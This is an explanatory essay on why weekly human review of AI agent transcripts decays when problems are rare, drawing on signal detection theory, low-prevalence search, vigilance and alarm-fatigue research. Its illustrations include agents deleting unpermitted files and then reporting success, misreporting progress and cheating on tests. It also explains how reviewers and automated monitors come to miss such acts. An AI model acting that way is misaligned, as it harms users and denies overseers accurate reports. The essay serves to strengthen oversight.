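# Why periodic human review decays when it rarely finds anything, and how to keep it working

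## What a periodic manual review is and what it means for one to decay

In a periodic review, a person reads a sample of records on a schedule, looking for problems that are rarely there. A senior radiologist who audits last month's scan reports is doing one, and so is an engineer who reads a few dozen system logs every Monday. The work is already finished, so the review cannot stop an error as it happens, but it can show that some kind of error is occurring so that someone changes the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between real-time oversight, where a person corrects single outputs, and systemic oversight, which often uses data gathered over days or weeks and aims to prevent future harm.

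Companies that build AI agents use reviews of this kind. An agent is a language model inside software that lets it work in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop as planning a step, acting, observing the outcome and repeating. A transcript is the record of one such run. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tells teams in its engineering guidance on testing agents to "sample transcripts to read weekly". In the same guidance, Anthropic notes that manual reading takes a lot of time, that its coverage is inconsistent, and that reviewer fatigue can affect its quality.

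Most weeks, such a review finds nothing. Over months or years, the lack of findings can cause the review to decay. The people who rely on it may not notice, because a decayed review also finds nothing.

### A running example

Suppose a team reads 50 randomly chosen agent transcripts a week. One transcript in 1,000 contains a serious problem, such as the agent deleting files it had no permission to touch and then reporting that everything went well. An attentive reader catches 80% of these problems, and a skimming reader catches 20%. The figures are illustrative.

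In a year the team reads 50 × 52 = 2,600 transcripts, which contain on average 2,600 × 0.001 = 2.6 bad ones. The attentive reader finds about 2.1 of them (2.6 × 0.8), while the skimmer finds about 0.5 (2.6 × 0.2).

| | Attentive reader | Skimming reader |
|---|---|---|
| Bad transcripts in the year's sample | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Expected finds in a year | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Expected misses in a year | 0.5 | 2.1 |
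| Weeks with no find, out of 52 | 50 | 51.5 |

The attentive reader catches four times as many bad transcripts as the skimmer, but the two look almost alike to the manager who receives the weekly result. The attentive reader has nothing to report in about 96 weeks out of 100, and the skimmer in about 99. Chance makes them even harder to tell apart, because in roughly one year in 13 the sample contains no bad transcript at all and even a perfect reader would find nothing.

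The actual rate may well be lower than one in 1,000. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade news site, reported OpenAI's figures for an automated monitor that checked tens of millions of the company's internal coding-agent runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert, or fewer than one in 10,000 runs. The company's own testers staged many of these, and no real conversation triggered an alert at the highest level. The monitor may have missed some problems, so the alerts do not give the true rate. But if one transcript in 10,000 were bad, the team in the example would see one about every four years.

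### Hits, misses and the two things that make a good reader

Readers flag the transcripts they think are bad. Flagging a bad transcript is a hit, letting one pass is a miss, and flagging one that is fine is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of bad transcripts that the reader flags, 80% for the attentive reader, and the miss rate is the remaining 20%. Prevalence is the share of all transcripts read that are bad, here 0.1%.

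With prevalence this low, overall accuracy is nearly useless as a measure. Suppose the attentive reader also raises a false alarm on one fine transcript in 1,000, or about 2.6 a year. Counting the misses too, this reader judges 99.88% of transcripts correctly, while someone who signs the form every week without opening a file scores 99.90%.

Psychologists describe this kind of task with signal detection theory, which Gaube and colleagues also apply to the monitoring of AI: the overseer gathers cues until the evidence seems strong enough to warrant stepping in. The theory splits performance into two parts, which *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) sets out for people judging AI output. Sensitivity, written d′, is the ability to tell signal from noise, or in this case bad transcripts from fine ones. The criterion, written c, is how much evidence the reader demands before flagging. In its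 standard form the theory calculates sensitivity as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For the attentive reader this gives 0.84 − (−3.09) = 3.93.

That reader's hit rate can fall to 20% in more than one way. A reader who skips the middle of every transcript no longer sees the evidence. If this reader still flags one fine transcript in 1,000, d′ drops to about 2.25, a loss of sensitivity. Another reader may read every line and notice as much as before, but want far stronger evidence before flagging a transcript to a colleague. For this reader, d′ stays at 3.93, but the criterion is stricter and the false alarm rate falls to about one in a million. The manager might mistake this change for an improvement because the flags that led nowhere have stopped. *Same Performance, Hidden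 Bias* similarly criticizes studies of AI-assisted decisions for measuring accuracy and how often people agree with the AI, because these measures don't reveal whether the system's design has changed people's threshold for evidence.

### Three kinds of decay

**The reader looks but misses.** The reader opens all 50 transcripts and gives them the usual time but misses a bad one, so a timesheet would not reveal the failure. This happens partly because the material is hard to follow. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists what an overseer of an agent has to track: the model's written reasoning, the tools it picks, the inputs it gives them, its changes of plan and its exchanges with other components, all of it long, dense and quickly produced. People are also poorly suited to long spells of passive monitoring, as Gaube and colleagues note. And when bad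 items become rare, readers miss a larger share of them, which is known as the low-prevalence effect.

**The reader looks less.** They might read ten transcripts properly and glance at forty, or sign off before reading. When the thing under review is a machine with a good record, researchers speak of automation complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines this as monitoring an automated system less often than the task requires, with performance failing as a result. The paper also cites research suggesting that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports a finding by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon that motivating people to oversee AI systems may become harder and more costly for organisations as those systems become more reliable.

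People who oversee coding agents describe much the same thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants checked less when the stakes were low, when time was short, or when the code was too large or unfamiliar to inspect efficiently. Several said they checked later tasks more carefully after experiencing or hearing about a failure. This evidence is partly self-reported, though the study's behavioural data were consistent with it. If seeing a failure is what restores attention, skimming tends to continue, because a skimmer finds fewer of the problems that would prompt closer reading. In the running example, the attentive reader finds one about twice a year and the skimmer about once every two years.

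**The check stops happening, or it is cut off from the transcripts it should cover or the people who should act on its flags.** The reader might change jobs and nobody take over the Monday slot, the script that draws the sample might leave out a newly launched agent, or flags might go to a mailbox that nobody opens. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a real case in which a setting meant for internal use switched off logging as well as blocking, so flagged traffic never reached any review. This sort of failure doesn't depend on the reader's skill. If all the bad transcripts come from the agent that the script leaves out, the attentive reader's expected finds fall from 2.1 a year to zero.

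The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Training readers to recognise problems does not fix a broken script, and a bored reader still will not read the files after the script is repaired. In practice the kinds also overlap, since someone who has skimmed for a year is unlikely to notice that half the files now arrive empty.

### Why "alarm fatigue" is the wrong name for a real likeness

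Strictly, alarm fatigue is close to the opposite of what happens when a review goes stale, though the term readily comes to mind. It involves sensory overload from too many alarms, which a review with two real finds a year does not cause. The APSF (2019), an American foundation for patient safety in anaesthesia, defines it as a slower or less frequent response to alarms in a health care provider who has experienced too many of them. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications and found that many gave no full definition. Its working definition, built from the rest, begins with repeated exposure to alarms that are frequent or call for no action, followed by sensory overload and emotional strain, and then reduced responsiveness.

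The word "fatigue" has still spread beyond alarms. Mitchell and colleagues use "approval fatigue" for users who click through an agent's permission requests without paying close attention to what they are approving. Calling a silent review a case of alarm fatigue stretches the word further, and the usual distinction between compliance and reliance shows why the term only partly fits. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* defines compliance as acting on an alarm when it sounds, and reliance as taking the absence of an alarm as a sign that all is well. False alarms reduce compliance, which is how a nurse on a noisy ward comes to ignore the monitor. Missed events reduce reliance, but only once people notice them. Nobody notices any during a quiet review, so reliance keeps growing.

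The nurse learns from experience that responding to an alarm usually leads nowhere, and the transcript reader learns the same about careful reading, because 999 transcripts in 1,000 turn out not to have needed it. Both are right about the ordinary case, but they also respond less when the exception comes. The two conditions need different treatments. A ward can cut the number of pointless alarms, but a team whose review already raises almost none can't do the same, so it needs some other way to give its readers practice and feedback.

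### Where organisations rely on human review

Many deployed AI systems depend on human checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues, which found that 74% of 86 deployed agent systems across 26 domains relied primarily on human evaluation. Human evaluation includes more than weekly reading, so the figure reflects reliance on people in general. Government testers also read transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses them to learn why an agent failed a test and whether it misreported its progress. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes how staff used AI tools to search transcripts for models cheating on tests. In finance, American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* warns banks adopting agents about complacent reviewers. Gaube and colleagues worked through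 oversight plans for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act also requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, though this requirement does not yet apply. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to monitor the system's operation, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Paragraph 4(b) requires that the system be provided to its user in a form that enables overseers to stay aware of automation bias, which it describes as a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately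 confirm a match before the user acts on it, with exceptions for some law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum uses.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. An amendment adopted in July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved that date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems that fall under EU product safety law, such as medical devices. According to the amendment's preamble, the dates moved because technical standards were late and there were delays in setting up national authorities and conformity checks. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities,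 whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must make awareness of the bias possible, but the deployer's staff will be reading the fiftieth transcript of the week. Article 14 sets no minimum hit rate and requires no test of whether an overseer would notice a problem. A reviewer could be fully aware of automation bias, as paragraph 4(b) intends, and still catch only 20% of the bad transcripts.

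## Why readers miss problems they seldom see

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, demonstrated the low-prevalence effect by asking volunteers whether pictures contained a tool. Each picture showed overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of objects on a noisy background, much like an X-ray of a suitcase. The volunteers could look for as long as they liked. They missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

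False alarms, by contrast, became less common as tools became rarer. Wolfe (2016) explains in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* that the experiment used ordinary volunteers instead of experts because collecting even a handful of rare targets takes thousands of trials, as many cases as a radiologist reads in a year. Each volunteer judged about 2,000 pictures at low prevalence, which at 1% included only about 20 tools.

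### How rarity changes a search

A leading explanation comes from *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010), which argues that rarity shifts two separate thresholds. The first is how much evidence a reader needs before flagging something. Suppose someone reading an agent transcript reaches a command that deletes a directory. If they don't see enough evidence that the agent lacked permission, they move on to the next passage and judge again. The second threshold is how long they search before deciding that the transcript is fine. When bad transcripts are rare, the reader demands more evidence at each passage and gives up sooner.

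Experiments that vary prevalence support this account. Wolfe and Van Wert found that volunteers' criterion changed with prevalence, as did the time they took to answer that no target was there, while their sensitivity and the time they took to answer that a target was present stayed the same. A single overall criterion could not explain this pattern. At very high prevalence, volunteers made more false alarms and fewer misses.

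Eye-tracking findings are consistent with the idea that people quit searching early. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes research in which people looked directly at fewer objects per picture as targets became rarer. CREST's *Detecting rare targets* reports that people searching for rare targets often look straight at one without recognising it, and tend to look at each object at most once.

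Wolfe also describes an older way of classifying misses in radiology. In a search error, the reader's eyes never land on the target. In a recognition error, they land on it for less than about half a second. In a decision error, the reader examines it at length but still dismisses it. Researchers have traditionally found the three about equally common. A transcript reader could likewise stop before the deletion, skim over it, or consider it and decide it was probably allowed. Clearer rules about permissions might help with decision errors, but they won't help if the reader never reached the passage.

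Demanding more evidence when problems are rare is reasonable for someone who wants to make few mistakes overall. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, give the example of a person who thinks they have seen a flying saucer and does well to doubt it. Signal detection theory gives the best threshold as

β = [(1 − prevalence) / prevalence] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

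where β is how many times likelier the evidence must be in a bad transcript than in a fine one before flagging is worthwhile. If both mistakes cost the same, β is 1 at 50% prevalence, 99 at 1%, and 999 at the running example's 0.1%.

Someone with the attentive reader's sensitivity who minded both mistakes equally would do best to catch only 58% of bad transcripts and wrongly flag one in 10,000 fine ones. The attentive reader catches 80%, and so already behaves as if a miss were about 12 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss were actually 1,000 times as bad, the best threshold would catch about 97.5% of bad transcripts and raise about 64 false alarms a year, or a little more than one a week. A reader is unlikely to use that threshold if the team treats every false alarm as an embarrassment.

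Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* argues that people have little voluntary control over how strict they are, and that reminding yourself of the stakes won't fix the problem. That may be slightly too pessimistic, since some experiments have weakened the effect with rewards or by raising motivation. Still, a reader who misses rare problems isn't necessarily careless, and telling them to concentrate is a weak remedy.

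### The size of the shift, and what feedback does to it

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, July 2026) is the largest synthesis so far. This meta-analysis combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a low-prevalence condition (1% to 30%) and one near 50%. It reports differences in standard deviations, as Hedges' g. For the criterion, g was −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46). The negative value means that people demanded more evidence when targets were rare, and a shift of this size is very large by the standards of psychology. Sensitivity showed no reliable change (g = 0.13, 95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37).

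There are signs of publication bias. The larger, more precise studies found smaller criterion shifts, a pattern that can arise when small studies with weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the experiments are the more likely cause. They also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons because the published papers did not report enough data. The true average shift may well be smaller than 1.80. Its direction is much more certain, because the range in which they expect future studies to fall, from −3.50 to −0.10, is entirely below zero.

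Surprisingly, the criterion shift was larger when people learned after every picture whether they were right than when they got no feedback, by about 0.97 on the same scale. Caruso and colleagues suggest that when targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that an empty picture was empty, and each confirmation strengthens the habit of answering "nothing there". Summaries at the end of a block of trials had no reliable effect, but the six comparisons behind that finding all came from one publication.

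The shift also grew as the gap between the two prevalence levels widened, which is a concern for transcript review. Most of the low-prevalence conditions were between 2% and 5%, and few were below 1%, so the running example, at 0.1%, is outside the well-studied range.

*The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, examined rarer targets by analysing millions of searches from a mobile phone game in which players inspect X-rayed luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the game's 78 illegal items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these items on only 27% of occasions, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. The players were not professionals, and they had less practice with the rarest items, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the gap.

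The game shows that the frequency of each type of target matters as well as the overall frequency. Mitroff makes the same point about mammograms, where roughly one in 100 shows cancer but a particular sign of cancer may be ten times rarer. So a transcript reader who regularly finds agents exaggerating their progress could still be poor at noticing the one that copied a password into a public file.

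### When readers widen what counts as bad

Under some conditions rarity has the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people a long series of dots ranging from blue to purple and asked whether each one was blue. As blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue. When threatening faces became rare, they began to see neutral faces as threatening. When unethical proposals for scientific studies became rarer, they called a wider range of proposals unethical, as one of the researchers recounts in Undark's *Why Our Brains Constantly Create New Threats*.

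Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, tested whether feedback explains why people miss rare tools but find extra blue dots. They had 60 people judge coloured dots online, once with feedback after each answer and once without. Half the dots were blue for the first 200 trials of each condition, and then without warning only 10% were. After the drop, people called fewer dots blue when they had feedback and more when they didn't. Sensitivity stayed about the same in both conditions. A second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results, except that people who had feedback first did not widen the category in the later condition without feedback. They seem to have kept the strict criterion they had just learned.

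Lyu and colleagues think that people track how often they answer yes and, if someone tells them when they are wrong, how often they make mistakes. If their yes answers become rare and nobody tells them why, they may suspect that they have become too strict and start to answer yes to doubtful cases. When targets are rare, most things on the screen are harmless, so a larger share of the mistakes are false alarms. People who are told about their mistakes reduce these false alarms by answering yes less often.

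Widening occurs less consistently than the shift towards strictness. Lyu and colleagues report a study in which fingerprint examiners missed more rare matches with feedback but showed no shift in either direction without it. Caruso and colleagues describe the same pattern in experiments on road hazards and cancerous blood cells. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) found that, in visual search, people without feedback raised more false alarms when targets were rare, but their misses did not reliably change.

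When someone who reads transcripts every week flags one, a colleague looks into it and may tell them that nothing was wrong, but if they pass a bad one, usually nobody finds out. Lyu and colleagues note that the effects of such partial feedback are unknown, but their reasoning implies that hearing about false alarms and never about misses should make a reader more reluctant to flag. A reader who hears nothing about any flag might instead start reporting trivial things. The manager would then keep seeing flags even if serious problems were becoming rarer or the reader was missing them.

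### Whether training and experience protect a reader

Professionals show the low-prevalence effect too. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested 125 new US airport security officers as part of their final evaluation. The officers found a larger share of the threats when half the simulated bags contained one than when 5% or fewer did. But they received feedback only in the part of the test where threats were common, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

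The study closest to a working review is by Evans and colleagues, who slipped 100 mammograms, half with confirmed cancer, into the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case as out of the ordinary. They missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers.

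The two readings differed in more than prevalence, which weakens the comparison. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in an experiment and that no patient's care depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues reply that this should, if anything, have made the radiologists less careful, which would have hidden the effect.

The false alarm rates were 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that was not statistically significant. Combined with the hit rates, they give a d′ of about 1.4 for the clinic and 1.8 for the laboratory. The radiologists were stricter in the clinic, but they may also have been somewhat worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue. Interruptions, time pressure or quitting early could have contributed to that. The study is good evidence that experts miss more in ordinary work than a test would suggest, but it is less clear how much of the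 gap comes from rarity alone.

An unchanged area under the ROC curve does not rule out extra misses when disease is rare. An ROC curve plots hits against false alarms at every possible threshold, so the area beneath it measures how well readers separate diseased cases from healthy ones, wherever they set their own threshold. If rarity moves only that threshold, the area should stay the same. Some laboratory studies of radiologists seem to show that prevalence makes no difference. Gur and colleagues reported in 2003 that changing the prevalence of disease did not affect the area, but when they reanalysed their data in 2008, they found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence in a way that fits a shift in threshold.

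Other laboratory results for radiologists are mixed, but Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference in the size of the shift between professionals and novices. Expertise can also make readers miss what they are not looking for. In an experiment that Wolfe describes, 24 radiologists searched stacks of chest scans for small white lung nodules. The researchers had put a picture of a gorilla into five slices of one stack, and only four of the radiologists reported it. Finding one target can also make a person less likely to report a second in the same image. A transcript reader who has a checklist of known failures, or who has just noted a minor fault, might similarly overlook something stranger further down.

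Radiologists rarely learn straight away whether they were right, but they know from years of practice that cancer is rare in screening. This may explain why the clinic result differs from the experiments in which people who got no feedback did not become stricter. Caruso and colleagues argue that feedback matters largely because people learn from it how rare targets are. CREST likewise reports that expectations build up slowly, and that long experience affects them more than recent trials or forecasts do. A transcript reader who has found two problems in a year has also learned that problems are rare, without anyone scoring their answers. They are probably more likely to miss serious problems than to invent them, and a single find may not change their expectations for long.

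### How attention falls during a sitting

People also miss more targets as a single spell of watching goes on. This decline is called the vigilance decrement, and it is distinct from the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss rare targets more often than frequent ones. The classic demonstration is Norman Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), which followed a question from the Royal Air Force about why radar operators on long patrols missed signs of submarines. In his clock test, a pointer moved around a blank dial in small steps, one a second, and occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. People watched it alone for two hours and pressed a key whenever they saw a double jump. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that.

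Psychologists still disagree about the cause. The traditional view is that watching is hard work that uses up a limited supply of attention, so people become less able to tell a signal from the background. *Meta-analysis of the Sensitivity Decrement in Vigilance* (See, Howe and colleagues, 1995), which pooled 42 studies, supports the claim that this ability declines.

Another view is that people see as well as before but learn that signals are rare, and so need stronger evidence before they report one. In experiments from the 1960s, Colquhoun and Baddeley found a steeper decline in detection when the practice session had contained many more signals than the test. The same could easily happen to a new transcript reader who trains on a folder full of known failures. They will start the job expecting to find plenty, then lower that expectation over the first few months of fine transcripts.

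*A critical examination of the evidence for sensitivity loss in modern vigilance tasks* (Thomson, Besner and Smilek, 2016) argues that much of the apparent loss of sensitivity could come from the way researchers calculate it when false alarms are close to zero. Suppose a watcher with a d′ of 3.3 becomes much stricter, so that their false alarm rate falls from one in 100 to one in 10,000. Their hit rate drops from about 83% to 34%, with no change in d′. But if the test contains only 200 harmless events, the stricter watcher will almost certainly raise no false alarms, and the formula for d′ cannot take a rate of zero. Researchers often replace the zero with 1/(2N), where N is the number of harmless events, here giving one in 400. The calculated d′ is then about 2.4, so the watcher appears to have lost sensitivity although they have only become stricter. Anyone who scores a transcript reader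 faces the same difficulty, because 2,600 transcripts a year are far too few to measure a false alarm rate of one in a million.

A simpler explanation is inattention. The task is dull, so people's minds wander, and for a few seconds they do not take in the dial at all. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, tried to separate the possibilities by testing 99 young adults with signals of different strengths. People with a stricter criterion miss mostly faint signals, whereas people whose attention lapses miss even obvious ones. The study found evidence that, between the start and end of the session, people's criterion became stricter, their sensitivity fell and their attention lapsed more often. All three explanations can therefore apply at once, and the mixture probably varies with the task.

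### What carries over to reading transcripts

Mackworth's double jump lasted only a moment and the machine set the pace, whereas a transcript stays on the screen and its reader can slow down, scroll back or take a break. Wolfe makes the same distinction between vigilance tasks, whose signals are brief, and medical screening, where the image remains until the reader moves on. Transcript readers can recover from a short lapse in attention if they notice it and reread the passage. Often they won't notice, because people can run their eyes down a page of familiar-looking tool calls without realising that they have stopped reading.

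Some vigilance research uses cognitive tasks, which are closer to reading because they require thought more than sharp eyesight. A typical task shows pairs of easily read digits, and the watcher must respond when the two differ by no more than one. See and colleagues found that the loss of sensitivity depended partly on whether a task was sensory or cognitive, so the figures from the clock test do not transfer directly to work with symbols. Even the digit tasks usually show each pair only briefly and at a fixed pace. They make it plausible that judgement declines over a long sitting, but they don't show whether the fiftieth transcript gets a worse reading than the fifth. The choice of session length therefore rests partly on analogy.

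The low-prevalence effect is more likely to apply to transcript review, because it appears even when people have unlimited time and the target stays in view. The mammography study also found a high miss rate in ordinary professional work spread over months, which is much closer to a weekly review than viewing 2,000 pictures in a laboratory is. Quitting early could cause more misses in transcripts than in pictures, since a person can take in much of a picture at a glance but sees nothing of a page they never scroll to. Skipping pages would also lower sensitivity, even though the picture experiments found no reliable loss.

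There is little direct evidence about reading. Caruso and colleagues sorted their experiments into searches of medical images, simulated baggage, objects, shapes and letters, none of which involves following a long written record. Wolfe (2022) compares the typos that authors miss in their own papers to the clearly visible letters that people miss in 5% to 10% of laboratory searches, and suggests that proofreading errors may be failures of vigilance or failures to keep searching after finding one error. But Wolfe does not measure what happens when typos become rare. In experiments by Levari and colleagues, people did read written research proposals, and rarity changed how they judged them. But they were deciding whether a proposal was ethical, whereas a transcript reader must first find the one line in several thousand that calls for a decision.

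It is also unclear how a weekly schedule affects the miss rate. Laboratory volunteers see hundreds of items in an hour, while the team in the running example reads 50 transcripts and then does other work for a week. The week between sessions might limit the decline that comes from long watching, but it would do less to change the expectation, formed over months, that nothing will turn up. The results here don't justify giving the team a specific miss rate, such as 30%. To measure it, the team would have to plant known bad transcripts in the sample and count how many its readers flag.

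## Why scrutiny falls as uneventful reviews accumulate

Reviewers can miss rare problems even when they read every page, but after weeks or months of finding nothing, they also start to read less. The material grows familiar, most of the flags they follow up turn out to be false, and they come to trust the system they are checking. Reading less is more clearly a mistake in some of these cases than in others.

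### Habituation to things that look the same

People respond less and less to something they meet repeatedly without consequence, which psychologists call habituation. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, explains it as an unconscious comparison. When people first see a computer warning, they form a mental model of it. If a later warning matches the model, they rely on the model and pay less attention to the warning itself. Their attention returns when a warning looks different. It also partly returns when they see a familiar warning after a break, because the model fades from memory.

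To measure this, the researchers put 15 people in a brain scanner for about half an hour on each of five consecutive days. The volunteers rated the severity of 40 security warnings, each shown four times a day among pictures of ordinary software. Half the warnings always looked the same, while the rest kept changing, for example by gaining a red background or a jiggling animation. The researchers also showed new software pictures each day as a comparison, to tell habituation from tiredness.

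Eye tracking showed that people's eyes came to rest on each warning an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.4 times on the fifth. Activity in the brain's visual areas also fell as warnings repeated. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the overall decline, which was slower for warnings that changed their appearance.

The second experiment tested behaviour in an app store that the researchers built and 102 students used on their own phones for 15 weekdays. Each day the students installed three apps and ranked them. Before every download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they must refuse, such as deleting their photos or recording from the microphone at any time. About 37% of the warnings contained one of these four, so they were not rare.

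Over the three weeks, the share of these risky warnings that students heeded fell from 87% to 64%. It fell to 55% among students whose warnings never changed appearance, compared with 76% among those whose warnings varied. In the paper's statistical model, each additional unchanging warning multiplied the odds of heeding a risky one by about 0.973. Compounded over the 71 or so warnings a typical student saw, this would lower the odds from 8 to 1 to about 1.2 to 1, or the probability from 89% to 54%. After a break of a day or more, the odds were about 2.2 times higher, although that estimate is imprecise.

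The students' behaviour had changed much more than their stated opinion. In a survey at the end, they still rated their concern about the four forbidden permissions at 6 out of 7 on average. This suggests that they hadn't simply learned that the warnings didn't matter, even though the apps were safe, so ignoring a warning did no harm, while heeding it meant finding another app.

Transcripts vary far more than pop-up warnings do, and a week's break may restore more attention than a night's, so these rates don't apply to a weekly review. Transcripts resemble warnings in the parts that repeat, such as the standard instructions at the top, the usual sequence of tool calls and the cheerful summary at the end. Vance and colleagues cite an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and others in which people saw the same message many times in quick succession before its contents changed. Only 14% noticed the change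 immediately. A transcript reader might likewise miss a deleted directory reported in the closing summary.

### When most flags are false

Someone has to follow up the flags that a review produces. If nearly all of them lead nowhere, that person has good reason to expect the same of the next one. The share of flags that are real depends on three rates:

share real = (prevalence × hit rate) / [prevalence × hit rate + (1 − prevalence) × false alarm rate]

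Suppose an automated monitor screens 100,000 transcripts, of which 0.1% are bad, as in the running example. It catches 80% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 2% of the fine ones. It therefore flags 80 of the 100 bad transcripts and 1,998 of the 99,900 fine ones. Only 80 of the 2,078 flags are correct, or about one in 26.

A better hit rate barely raises the share of flags that are real. If the monitor caught every bad transcript, one flag in 21 would be real. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.2% would raise the share to more than one in four. The attentive reader in the running example wrongly flags only one fine transcript in 1,000, and nearly half of that reader's flags are real.

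If only one flag in 26 is real, there is about a 46% chance that a new staff member's first 20 flags will all be false. If the monitor screened the team's 50 transcripts a week, it would raise about one flag a week, so the new colleague could easily see nothing but false flags for the first four months.

Making false alarms rarer usually means missing more real problems. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example from auto mode, an automated check that blocks risky actions by the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The check's fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions. A slower second stage, which reconsiders whatever the first one flags, cut this to 0.4%. But the share of real overreaching actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%, in a test set of only 52 such actions. If one action in 1,000 were bad, about one flag in 92 would be real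 after the first stage and one in six after the second. A reviewer could plausibly stay interested in the second list of flags, but it would leave out more of the bad actions.

Hospitals have had such ratios for decades. The Joint Commission's *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), an alert from a body that accredits US hospitals, estimated that 85% to 99% of alarm signals need no clinical intervention. The monitor above, at 96%, would fall in that range. The alert describes a man with a head injury whose heart rate was climbing and blood oxygen was falling. Staff responded only after an hour, when another alarm signalled that he had stopped breathing, and he later died. Hospitals had reported 98 alarm-related events to the Commission over three and a half years, 80 of them fatal. In 36 of the events, someone had inappropriately turned alarm signals off. Reporting was mostly voluntary,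 so the figures cannot show how common such events are.

Alarm safety then featured in the US National Patient Safety Goals every year from 2014 to 2025, according to *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*. The share of alarms that are clinically relevant seems to have changed little. *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, a 2025 study of two intensive care units, cites research in which fewer than 15% of alarms were clinically relevant. It also cites a children's hospital with 5,300 alarms a day, 95% of them false. In one survey cited by *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms.

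Records of what staff actually do are less bleak. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, collected 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months. About 85% were technical, such as a loose electrode. Staff confirmed the most severe clinical alarms in a median of 11 seconds and the less severe ones in 132 seconds. They responded more slowly when alarms were more frequent, but mainly to the less severe ones. By the study's estimates, an extra 100 alarms an hour would add less than a second to the median response time for a severe alarm and about 21 seconds for a less severe one.

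This looks more like triage than a general loss of responsiveness. The comparison is imperfect because staff had to confirm severe alarms at the bedside, while lesser ones could fall silent by themselves. Johansson and colleagues also could not tell which alarms were false or whether patients came to harm. Even so, staff kept up their response to the alarms that mattered most, which they could do because the monitor gave those alarms a different sound. Reviewers have no such cue when all the transcript flags in a list look the same.

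More flags can therefore make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a monitor that flags five actions a day for human review with one that flags five hundred, and argues that the second can have the worse outcome because the reviewer tires and starts to approve everything. The paper's results come from modelling rather than from observing people, so they support the direction of the effect but don't establish how many flags are safe.

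### Trust in a machine with a good record

A good record can also lead to automation complacency. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) varied a machine's reliability. Volunteers looked for a perfect letter T among lopsided ones on a cloudy background, while simulated software drew a blue box around each T it supposedly found. The researchers told the volunteers that the boxes would sometimes be wrong and that the final answer was their own.

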